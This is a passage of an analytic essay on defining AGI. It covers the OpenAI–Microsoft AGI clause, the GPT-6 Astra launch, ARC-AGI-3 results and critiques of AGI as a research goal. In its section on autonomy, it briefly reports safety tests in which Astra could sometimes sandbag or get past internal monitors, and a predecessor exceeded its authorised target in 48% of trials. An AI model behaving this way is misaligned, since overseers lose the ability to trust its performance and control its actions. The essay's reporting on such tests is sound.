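In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on a more concrete test in a 2023 agreement that the companies had not disclosed. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive, about $100 billion. The Decoder's summary of the same report adds a second condition, that the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

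The reported test was whether a system could generate the profits, so OpenAI did not need to have earned them. The company was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. In principle, it could have built a system in 2025, forecast $100 billion in profits from it, and declared AGI that year, though Microsoft would presumably have disputed the forecast. The reported wording also has no time limit, so a system that could earn $1 billion a year for a century would qualify.

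This test favoured Microsoft, which would lose its rights only when the technology could make enough profit to pay early investors everything they were due. Microsoft also still benefited from a late declaration. OpenAI kept the power to declare AGI but now needed a plausible profit forecast to do so. A system's potential profits are much harder to check than past profits, especially from outside the company. As with any profit test, even a correct forecast would have revealed little about the system's abilities.

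The Decoder also repeats a claim by one of The Information's sources that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is accurate, the clause was already weaker than it looked. Even so, Fortune describes reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration of AGI.

#### The expert panel

By October 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation. It stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a press analysis of the deal. Microsoft used this leverage to win favorable terms. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify this. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through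 2032, including models developed after AGI.

A panel is better than letting one party decide alone, but OpenAI's announcement did not name the experts, explain who would choose them, or give the definition they would apply. The panel would have to verify any declaration OpenAI made, but the announcement gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to start the process, so OpenAI could still decide on its own not to declare AGI.

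OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, because its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end once the panel verified it. If those payments were $1 billion a year, verification a year earlier would save OpenAI $1 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. But Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would recover very roughly $270 million through the value of its shares. That would leave Microsoft about $730 million worse off, not counting the loss of its exclusive rights, which also lasted only until AGI.

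One term of the new agreement gave Microsoft a reason to prefer an earlier declaration. Microsoft could pursue AGI independently, but until OpenAI declared AGI, any models Microsoft built for that purpose using OpenAI's technology had to stay within limits on computing power. These limits probably mattered less than the payments, since OpenAI described them as far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

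#### The end of the clause

In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms without mentioning AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
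| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Where OpenAI could sell access for software developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | On any cloud |

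The payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as meaning that the AGI clause is dead, and he notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. No one has to declare AGI under these terms, and a declaration would not change the contractual payments. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early in return for a cap and the freedom to use other clouds. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but no longer risks losing this income because of a declaration. The end date is clear to everyone, but OpenAI did not publish the amount of the cap.

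The clause had already lost its original purpose in October 2025. In 2019 it was meant to keep the most powerful systems out of a commercial licence, but under the October terms Microsoft would get them until 2032 even if a panel confirmed that they were AGI. The April agreement removed the remaining financial consequences.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap" and ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman suggested that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI arrived around this time, perhaps with this model.

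Brockman was much less definite about what he was claiming. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added, "I think we're there", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

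Only days earlier, Sam Altman had told the Sources podcast that AGI was "at best" a "very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. He added that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. Brockman's claim is compatible with Altman's remarks, but if AGI has no clear definition, nobody can show that Brockman was wrong, and his announcement carries very little information.

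Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term that OpenAI can now use without consequence. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* counts 129 days between the April agreement and the launch, but notes that the order of events does not prove a motive. Whatever the motive was, the incentives changed. If Brockman had made the same remarks under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would presumably have wanted to know whether they amounted to a declaration. A formal declaration would have gone to the panel, which could have publicly rejected it. In September 2026, nothing in the contract discouraged him from making the claim loosely.

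It is also a little strange to treat AGI as if it mattered less as a "mission concept" than as a "contractual trigger". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so if its president believes AGI exists, the mission applies to a product already on sale.

### Testing Astra against the Charter

The Charter's definition of AGI still stands, and each of its three phrases needs different evidence.

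#### "Highly autonomous"

Astra's main advance is in using a computer as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes it filling out forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data and testing websites. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) notes that these figures come from an offline subset of the test.

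This is good evidence that Astra can work without someone steering every step. It is weaker evidence that Astra has the high autonomy a job requires, since a person may have to manage a project for months. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. Tech Trenches gives 13.3 for Sol, so the improvement is large, but a business that handed its workflows over to Astra would still need people to catch a lot of failures. OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese acknowledged that humans would still direct the work when she told reporters that she expected them to do so "at a much higher level", which is a plausible account of how people will use Astra.

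How much independence people can safely give Astra is a separate question. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Business Standard reports that under adversarial testing Astra could sometimes underperform on purpose or get past internal monitors. A company might reasonably keep a person in charge of such a system even if it could do the whole task alone.

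#### "Outperform humans"

Astra outperforms almost everyone on some tests. OpenAI reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and says the model has helped solve open problems in the field. OpenAI also reports 100% on ExploitBench, which tests skill at exploiting software flaws.

The results on office work are harder to interpret. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. "Outperform" requires a comparison with people doing the same tasks, and the score alone doesn't show whether a competent office worker would have scored 40% or 95%. OpenAI does offer one impressive comparison of speed, a job search that Astra completed in 2 minutes 51 seconds and that would take a person five hours. But speed alone doesn't show whether Astra found the right jobs.

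#### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's own test, GDPval, comes much closer to this phrase. Published in September 2025, it consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. According to Tech Trenches, these are one-shot tasks in which the model gets an assignment and produces a finished piece of work. Such tasks are a real part of many jobs, for example writing a report from a set of documents. GDPval doesn't test how a model responds when a client changes her mind in the third week, or when a colleague finds a mistake that affects everything done since.

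OpenAI did not publish a GDPval result for Astra in the launch announcement or in the system card, the technical document released with the model. EconoTimes (2026) reported at the end of October that OpenAI had given no result. The omission was odd because OpenAI was welcoming people to the AGI era, and GDPval was the test most relevant to its own definition of AGI. The reason may be mundane, such as a preference for newer tests like AutomationBench.

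As Tech Trenches fairly points out, a high GDPval score would not prove AGI, and the lack of one does not rule it out. To get from a score to a claim about "most" work, someone would also have to estimate what share of all paid work consists of tasks like those in GDPval, and decide whether to measure that share in jobs, wages or hours.

Brockman's broadest claim at the launch was that Astra can do anything a person can do with a computer, according to Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra'yı duyurdu*. Astra's score of 72.6% on a test of computer use suggests this is an exaggeration. Even if the claim were literally true, Astra would meet the Charter's definition of AGI only if computer work makes up most economically valuable work, or if OpenAI never meant to include physical jobs.

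The launch results support the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" fairly well for short projects, and "outperform humans" for certain kinds of task. They do not establish that Astra does so "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had not published a proper test of paid work when Brockman made his claim, so it was still possible that Astra would pass one.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The result that drew the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a test that has little to do with paid work. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs it as a successor to François Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. The test puts an AI agent in a game-like environment it has never seen, without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. Human testers solve essentially all the environments.

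ARC Prize reported two scores for the same Astra model on this test. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the game, sends back its moves and controls what it can remember.

The scores differ mainly because of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also lets Astra retain its internal reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard says the standard test removes the model's memory after every move, which is slightly overstated because the notes remain. Those notes are useful, but the model may not know which details to write down.

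The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since every model gets the same harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points out that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. The 99.9% score is arguably the better guide to what Astra can do in a favourable setup. That setup does not seem like cheating, since the human testers could remember their own reasoning too. The Charter also refers to "systems", and a model with its memory software is a system. Anyone who relies on the higher score should check that customers get the same setup.

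There were signs before Astra that harnesses can make an enormous difference. Franzen reports that in August 2026 Nvidia announced a 100% score on all 25 public environments of ARC-AGI-3, using its own agent architecture. Developers can study the public environments in advance, so this result is weaker evidence of learning something new, but it does show that a perfect score can depend heavily on what engineers build around a model.

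Astra's efficiency is the more interesting result, because Chollet defined intelligence as the efficient acquisition of new skills. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called it the best model his organisation had tested and "a meaningful step change". These counts of actions in the game do not measure how much training Astra had before it started, which also matters under Chollet's definition.

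Even so, ARC Prize declined to call the result proof of AGI. Its environments are closed, so the agent can find everything it needs inside the game, and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Most jobs are not like this. A sales manager can make the same offer to two similar customers and get opposite answers, and she may never learn why. ARC Prize had good reason to be cautious, and its refusal is somewhat more credible because it would have gained a lot of attention by announcing that someone had passed a test called ARC-AGI.

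### Has AGI arrived?

The case that AGI has been reached starts with breadth. One model can do research-level mathematics, lay out a circuit board, format a legal agreement, draft a tax return and learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person. No single human is good at all of these. Brockman's 2019 description of AGI as mastering more fields than any one human fits Astra considerably better than the Charter's definition does. A second argument is that demanding flawless work holds the model to a standard people don't apply to their colleagues, who also make errors and need supervision.

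Supporters can add that sceptics keep changing the test. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Alberto asks what useful laboratory test is left when models are solving century-old conjectures. Many AI researchers in 2019 might well have called Astra AGI if someone had described its results to them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had already claimed in March 2026, before Astra, that AGI was here, and he called Astra AGI as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Nvidia sells the chips that Astra was trained on, so his opinion is not disinterested. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar argument about much weaker models in 2023. They based it on generality, and that argument has become stronger as models have improved.

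The case for no is that passing exams is different from holding a job. In Tech Trenches, a working software developer describes models whose answers read well but miss the detail on which the solution depends, so he still has to catch the mistake. This is one person's experience, and he does not claim to have run a controlled comparison. But an employer would care most about what he describes, which is whether one can delegate the work and trust the result. Much paid work lacks the clear check on answers that mathematics problems and games provide, and mistakes may surface months later.

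Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry's claims, also disputed that Astra was AGI. Alberto observes that even Marcus does not deny that current models are impressive. The two sides disagree less about Astra's abilities than about what to call them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more restrained than Brockman. In an essay published with the launch, he argued that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", in the words of Tom's Hardware, and said that much remained to be done.

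Astra was also not clearly better than its competitors, which is another difficulty for Brockman. Tom's Hardware cites results from the testing company Artificial Analysis that put it roughly level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which came out earlier the same week. If general ability makes Astra AGI, then Fable 5.1 is probably AGI too, and the "AGI era" began with a competitor's product. The arrival date would then depend on which company announced it, so it would not be much of a scientific milestone.

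Much of the disagreement is over whether AGI means doing a very wide range of tasks at a human level or replacing a person in a job. There is a respectable case that AGI has arrived in the first sense, though Astra's uneven scores on office tasks leave room for doubt. Nobody had produced the evidence needed to show that it had arrived in the second sense, which is closer to the Charter. A convincing test would give Astra and a group of professionals the same jobs for several months, with the same tools and managers, and have people judge the work without knowing who did it.

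Alberto would go further and judge Astra only by its effect on the world, such as whether it raises global GDP by 5% or 10%. Such a rise would be very persuasive, but use lags behind ability, so flat growth in 2026 would be weak evidence of what Astra can do.

For now, no outside body has the job of deciding. Constantin notes that the US government's review of Astra before release was voluntary and gave no official clearance, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Neither process was set up to certify AGI. OpenAI has the authority to make its own formal declaration but has not done so, as far as its recent announcements show. Its October 2026 newsroom entries are for products such as GPT-6.1 Terra, and none says that the company has achieved AGI.

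## Should AGI be the goal of AI research at all?

Even a perfect test for AGI would not settle whether anyone should try to build it. Some critics think AI research would be better off with a different goal, or with many. Their argument differs from the case for prohibiting superintelligence, which rests mainly on danger, because someone could believe AGI would be perfectly safe and still think it a bad goal for a scientific field.

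### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues make the most detailed case against AGI as the goal of AI research. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. Some of the group work at Google or at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" lists the *illusion of consensus* as one trap of making AGI the goal. A scientist who wants a machine that learns like a child and an investor who wants one that replaces office staff can both support AGI, though they would fund different projects. The paper doesn't object to people disagreeing about what AGI means, because people also dispute what privacy means, and this helps the concept adapt to new technology.

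*Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* argues that vague goals weaken experiments, a problem it calls "supercharging bad science". It cites a 2022 paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without establishing that this is what the word means when applied to people. Vague goals also make it easy to present a lucky finding as a confirmed prediction. If a team runs 40 tests, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, an average of two will show one. If the hypothesis was only "progress towards AGI", the team could present any of those improvements as confirming it.

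Researchers are *presuming value-neutrality* when they treat a choice about values as purely technical. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a formula that scores an agent by its rewards, regardless of whom it helps or harms. Legg and Hutter could fairly answer that one can measure an agent's ability without deciding what it should be used for, but a field that adopts the measure as its goal has also made a decision about what matters.

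A *goal lottery* occurs when a goal spreads through luck or incentives instead of merit. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades while the industry invested heavily in expert systems. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a similar distortion in definitions of AGI based on economic value, and in the race for top benchmark scores, which bring money and prestige even when they are a poor guide to real use. They are somewhat sceptical of Chollet's ARC puzzles for the same reason.

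*Generality debt* takes its name from "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. The shortcut here is calling a tool general and putting off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "general", including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, and coping with unfamiliar data. A "holistic" benchmark may be a bundle of separate tests, which don't always match what users need.

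Finally, *normalized exclusion* means leaving out the people a technology affects and the experts whose fields it is supposed to master. For example, image-recognition software from large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after its discovery. The paper also questions whether the reported $100 billion profit test for AGI would steer OpenAI towards the most useful products, especially for minority groups.

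The paper shows that these problems exist more convincingly than it shows that the goal of AGI causes or worsens them. The image-recognition failure, for example, came to light in 2015, before AGI was a common corporate goal, and researchers would probably chase benchmark scores even if nobody had coined the term "AGI". The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out a version of the AGI goal that avoids the traps, and it credits Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" with avoiding some of them.

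They recommend that AI research pursue many specific goals at once, chosen by a wider group of people. One such goal might be to halve the number of tumours a clinic's scans miss. Pursuing many goals would mean dividing computing power among different approaches instead of using most of it for AGI. The wider group would include users, experts from other fields, the people who label training data, and people affected by the results.

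### Are humans general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the word "general". They argue that most definitions of AGI use human intelligence as the model of generality, but evolution made humans good at a fairly narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, yet ordinary chess programs play far better. People think he is good at chess because they compare him with other people.

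Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. This is true, but it proves less than they suggest, because intelligence can be general without covering every possible problem, just as a general hospital doesn't have to treat every disease in every species.

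Their more substantial argument is that, with limited resources, a system that specialises in one kind of task should outperform one that spreads its effort over everything. They cite AlphaFold, and conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and do the laundry. They also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

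The theorem rules out a method that is best in every conceivable world, but one system could still be good at law, medicine and programming in the real one. Suppose a program sees the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next one. If every continuation is equally likely, noticing the pattern doesn't help, because 0 and 1 will each be right half the time. In the real world, patterns often continue, so a program that looks for them can do well on many different tasks.

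Whether breadth helps or hurts is therefore an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that it can hurt when they compete for the model's capacity. Recent results favour breadth more than the paper's slogan implies, since GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics problems and also learns unfamiliar games. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that some broad models send each query to specialised internal parts. But if that counts as specialisation, the disagreement is about how to build a general system rather than whether to build one.

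They propose replacing AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns. This measure is close to Chollet's idea and arguably better than a checklist of skills, but SAI is hardly a more modest goal than AGI. They deliberately leave "useful" undefined, so anyone who wanted a single score would have to decide how much weight to give learning chess relative to learning surgery.

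The paper also warns against relying on one kind of model. A language model writes its output one piece at a time, so small errors may accumulate. If each step has an independent chance $e$ of going wrong, the chance that all $n$ steps are right is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is only about 37%. But applying this formula to a model's final results assumes that it never notices and repairs a mistake. Astra completes most of the tasks in a computer-use test that take it around 40 minutes each, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the argument. There is still a case for funding several approaches, because the neglect of deep learning was a serious mistake.

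### The beliefs behind the goal

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many people want to build AGI. They point to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for these movements, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They trace the values behind much of the AGI project to eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded.

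In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of this. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future, and these assumptions are useful for an outsider to know. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all, when some effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space.

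Yudkowsky, a prominent believer, is an awkward case for the theory. His beliefs lead him to oppose building AGI, so they can't by themselves explain why others are building it. The origin of a goal also doesn't determine whether the goal is a good one. Someone might want AGI to speed up cancer research and have no opinion about the far future. The history is still relevant to the goal lottery, because it helps explain why a small group's ambition became the aim of an industry.

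Gebru and Torres also have an engineering objection that doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. Engineers normally test a product under "standard operating conditions". According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Gebru and Torres think this is hard to do for a system whose makers advertise it as able to act in any environment. They would prefer well-defined systems with a limited scope, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

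If a hospital wants a program that calculates doses for 50 drugs and 200 possible body weights, its engineers can check all 10,000 combinations. They can't check every possible request to a general assistant, because a nurse could ask it anything, in any words, and leave out any detail.

Developers can reply that they test for particular dangers instead of every possible use. For example, OpenAI tests whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, and Astra never did so in that test. Such tests are worth running, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of. Even in those situations, a system that passes 300 out of 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

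People also have general abilities, and society licenses them for particular jobs. A hospital could approve a general model for writing discharge letters and forbid it from setting doses. This is probably the best answer to Gebru and Torres, though much of their point still stands, since the safety case would rest on limiting the system's scope. Their objection also applies to today's chatbots, so developers can't wait until AGI arrives to address it.

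### How an undefined product attracts money

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the vagueness of AGI is useful to the people who sell it. He defines "deep hype" as the promise of a transformed civilisation at some unspecified time. Such a promise is almost impossible to check now, whereas ordinary hype concerns a product that soon either works or disappoints.

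He identifies nine uncertainties that sustain it. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Failure can be harder to see when a company promises AGI than when it promises cheaper insulin, because the company can change the date, the product or the definition. Investors with quite different hopes can also fund the same promise.

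His main example is OpenAI's April 2025 funding round, which raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, a record for a private technology company. He thinks promises of abundance and warnings of extinction have a similar effect on policy. Both make AGI seem inevitable, so politicians ask who should win the race rather than whether to have one.

The evidence for this theory is limited. Belsunces Gonçalves relies mostly on public statements by technology leaders, and some of his history is careless. For example, he places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development after a Senate hearing that took place in May. More importantly, OpenAI's investors could also see a popular product, ChatGPT, so the size of the funding round doesn't show how much the vague promise contributed. Anthropic has attracted investors while avoiding the term AGI, so the word itself may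 matter little, though "transformative AI" leaves investors almost as much to imagine.

Fears of extinction from AI have also helped people who wanted rules for AI companies, although he thinks deep hype advances an anti-regulatory programme. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes how a warning about extinction reached a speech to the European Parliament, and how Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of AI safety, came to chair a working group on the European Commission's code of practice.

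Greg Brockman's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI had arrived is another complication, because deep hype depends on the goal staying just out of reach. Once a company uses the term for a product it sells, customers can compare the promise with what they bought. The industry can still adopt a more distant goal, though, and Meta had already switched from general intelligence to superintelligence by mid-2025.

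### A milestone without consequences

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raise a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, arguing that reaching AGI would not in itself change anything. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and its use quickly affected the war and world politics, but they expect neither to be true of AGI.

They argue that technology affects the economy only when people use it. Electricity and computing took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. On safety, they distinguish a system's *capability*, what it can do, from its *power*, what people allow it to do. An AI system might design excellent medical experiments, but it can't perform them on patients unless someone lets it. If wealth and danger both depend on how people use AI and what they allow it to do, no level of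 capability will suddenly produce either.

They would say that businesses and governments have no reason to change their plans when a company announces AGI. The AGI clause was a partial exception while it lasted, only because OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that a declaration would have consequences.

How slowly AI must spread is less certain. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, asks what happens if systems can transfer skills from areas where training data is easy to collect. Astra's results partly support both views, since it does much better on general computer use than on automating business workflows.

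AI research may be the most important exception. A lab that builds an AI system capable of doing AI research can use it itself, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. If the system then helps build a better one, capability could rise quickly before the wider economy changes much. Narayanan and Kapoor think the difficulty of collecting data, the cost of computing power and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas would slow this down. They admit they could be wrong, and recommend early warning systems to detect rapid self-improvement. They also point out that a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself in this way, or could improve itself without being AGI.

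### What the goal is still good for

A vague goal can organise research even if it can't be used to tell when the research has succeeded. Sun recounts in *agi (disambiguation)* that Goertzel wanted a term that would bring together a community and set its work apart from narrow AI. Medicine has made a lot of progress pursuing "health" without defining it precisely.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defends AGI as an established field with real technical questions. He defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan experiments and learn about cause and effect. He therefore asks how much data and energy a system needs to learn something new. He also proposes that a learner should choose the least restrictive rule that still fits its task. In experiments on binary arithmetic, this improved generalisation by 110%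 to 500% compared with choosing the simplest rule. The experiments are specific, but binary arithmetic is far simpler than the work of a human scientist.

This answers the charge that AGI research must be bad science, but it doesn't show that AGI should be the main goal for all of AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to be as specific as doctors, who test particular treatments for particular diseases.

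Planning against danger is another reason to keep some kind of threshold, since a government can't prepare for AI progress in general. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, thinks it is time to drop the term AGI but understands that people use it to predict a point at which things will change, or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the first purpose, she suggests naming the milestone and explaining why it matters. One of her candidates is fully automated AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want to watch for. Planners need a threshold they can measure more than they need a definition, and milestones like these are much closer to such a threshold than AGI is.

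Progress in 2025 and 2026 has weakened the most sweeping criticism. Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI in 2025 as not technically feasible and almost entirely speculative, which is now harder to defend. GPT-5 had already more than doubled GPT-4's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and Astra later needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Goldfeder and colleagues cite, but dispute, a 2026 article in *Nature* claiming that AI already has human-level intelligence. One can reject that claim and still accept that researchers know how to make systems more general and can partly measure their generality.

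These results don't show that a high score predicts good work in a real job, or that anyone can test a system for every use. They also don't show that pursuing AGI was the best use of the money, because nobody knows what the same computing power would have achieved if funders had divided it among a hundred specific problems.

### Who chose the goal, and for whom?

Better AI cannot settle whether the right people chose AGI as the goal. A few researchers and founders adopted it first, and companies that could afford the computers made it the industry's goal. Even top universities have only a fraction of those companies' computing power, so they have much less influence over what the field tries to build.

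The choice also favours some interests over others. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that definitions of AGI contain incompatible values and assumptions. A system that outperforms people at most paid work is an attractive goal for employers but a more worrying one for people who depend on wages. If "economically valuable" means what people pay for, a parent's care for a child at home doesn't count.

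Defenders of the labs can reply that the public doesn't vote on research goals, and didn't vote on whether to develop the transistor. People can choose whether to use AI products, and elected governments can regulate them. This is a good answer for most inventions, but people who refuse to use AI still have to live in an economy that AI has changed. Unlike most inventors, the labs also claim to act for all of humanity.

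If AI research must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This sounds much like OpenAI's mission without the reference to AGI, and it is no more precise. They add that the people affected should help decide what counts as a benefit and should be able to hold developers to account as "rights-holders". They don't specify an institution that could do this, or how it would choose between a patient who wants faster drug research and an illustrator who wants to keep her income.

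## Why do labs promise AGI that benefits all of humanity, and what does the promise require?

OpenAI's founders believed that somebody would build AGI whether or not they took part. Their promise to benefit humanity came from that belief, and much of the reasoning is in emails they sent each other between 2015 and 2019. Many of these became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI email archives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects them along with others that OpenAI published in its defence. The collection is incomplete, and parties to the dispute selected much of it, but the emails are unusually frank.

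### The founding argument

Nobody at OpenAI set the argument out formally. It goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI, and nobody can prevent this for good.
2. Whoever builds and controls it will hold great power over everyone else.
3. Some of the likely builders would misuse that power or be careless with the technology.
4. A well-intentioned group could reduce the danger by building AGI first, or by staying close enough to the front to influence how others build it.
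5. Therefore a well-intentioned group should try to build AGI.

In May 2015 Sam Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "someone other than Google" should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he proposed five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when that wasn't obvious.

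The careless or dangerous builder they had in mind was mainly Google, which owned DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and objected to its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He has also said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. These are a competitor's views, and the emails contain no evidence that DeepMind planned to rule the world. One commenter on the email archive finds the fear of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, strange because his values seem to be quite standard humanist ones.

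OpenAI (2015) made a much milder case in its public founding announcement. It wrote that human-level AI could greatly help or damage society, and that it was hard to predict when it would come within reach. When it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI did not name Google or claim that AGI was near.

### The 2017 quarrel over control

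If AGI gives great power to whoever controls it, that applies to OpenAI's founders as much as to Google. Two of the founders confronted this problem in 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company.

By then the founders thought AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, they agreed with Musk that a for-profit was the next step. Greg Brockman sketched a plan in which the nonprofit would become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018 and later a "government project", with question marks in place of a date. So at least one founder did not expect AGI to stay in private hands.

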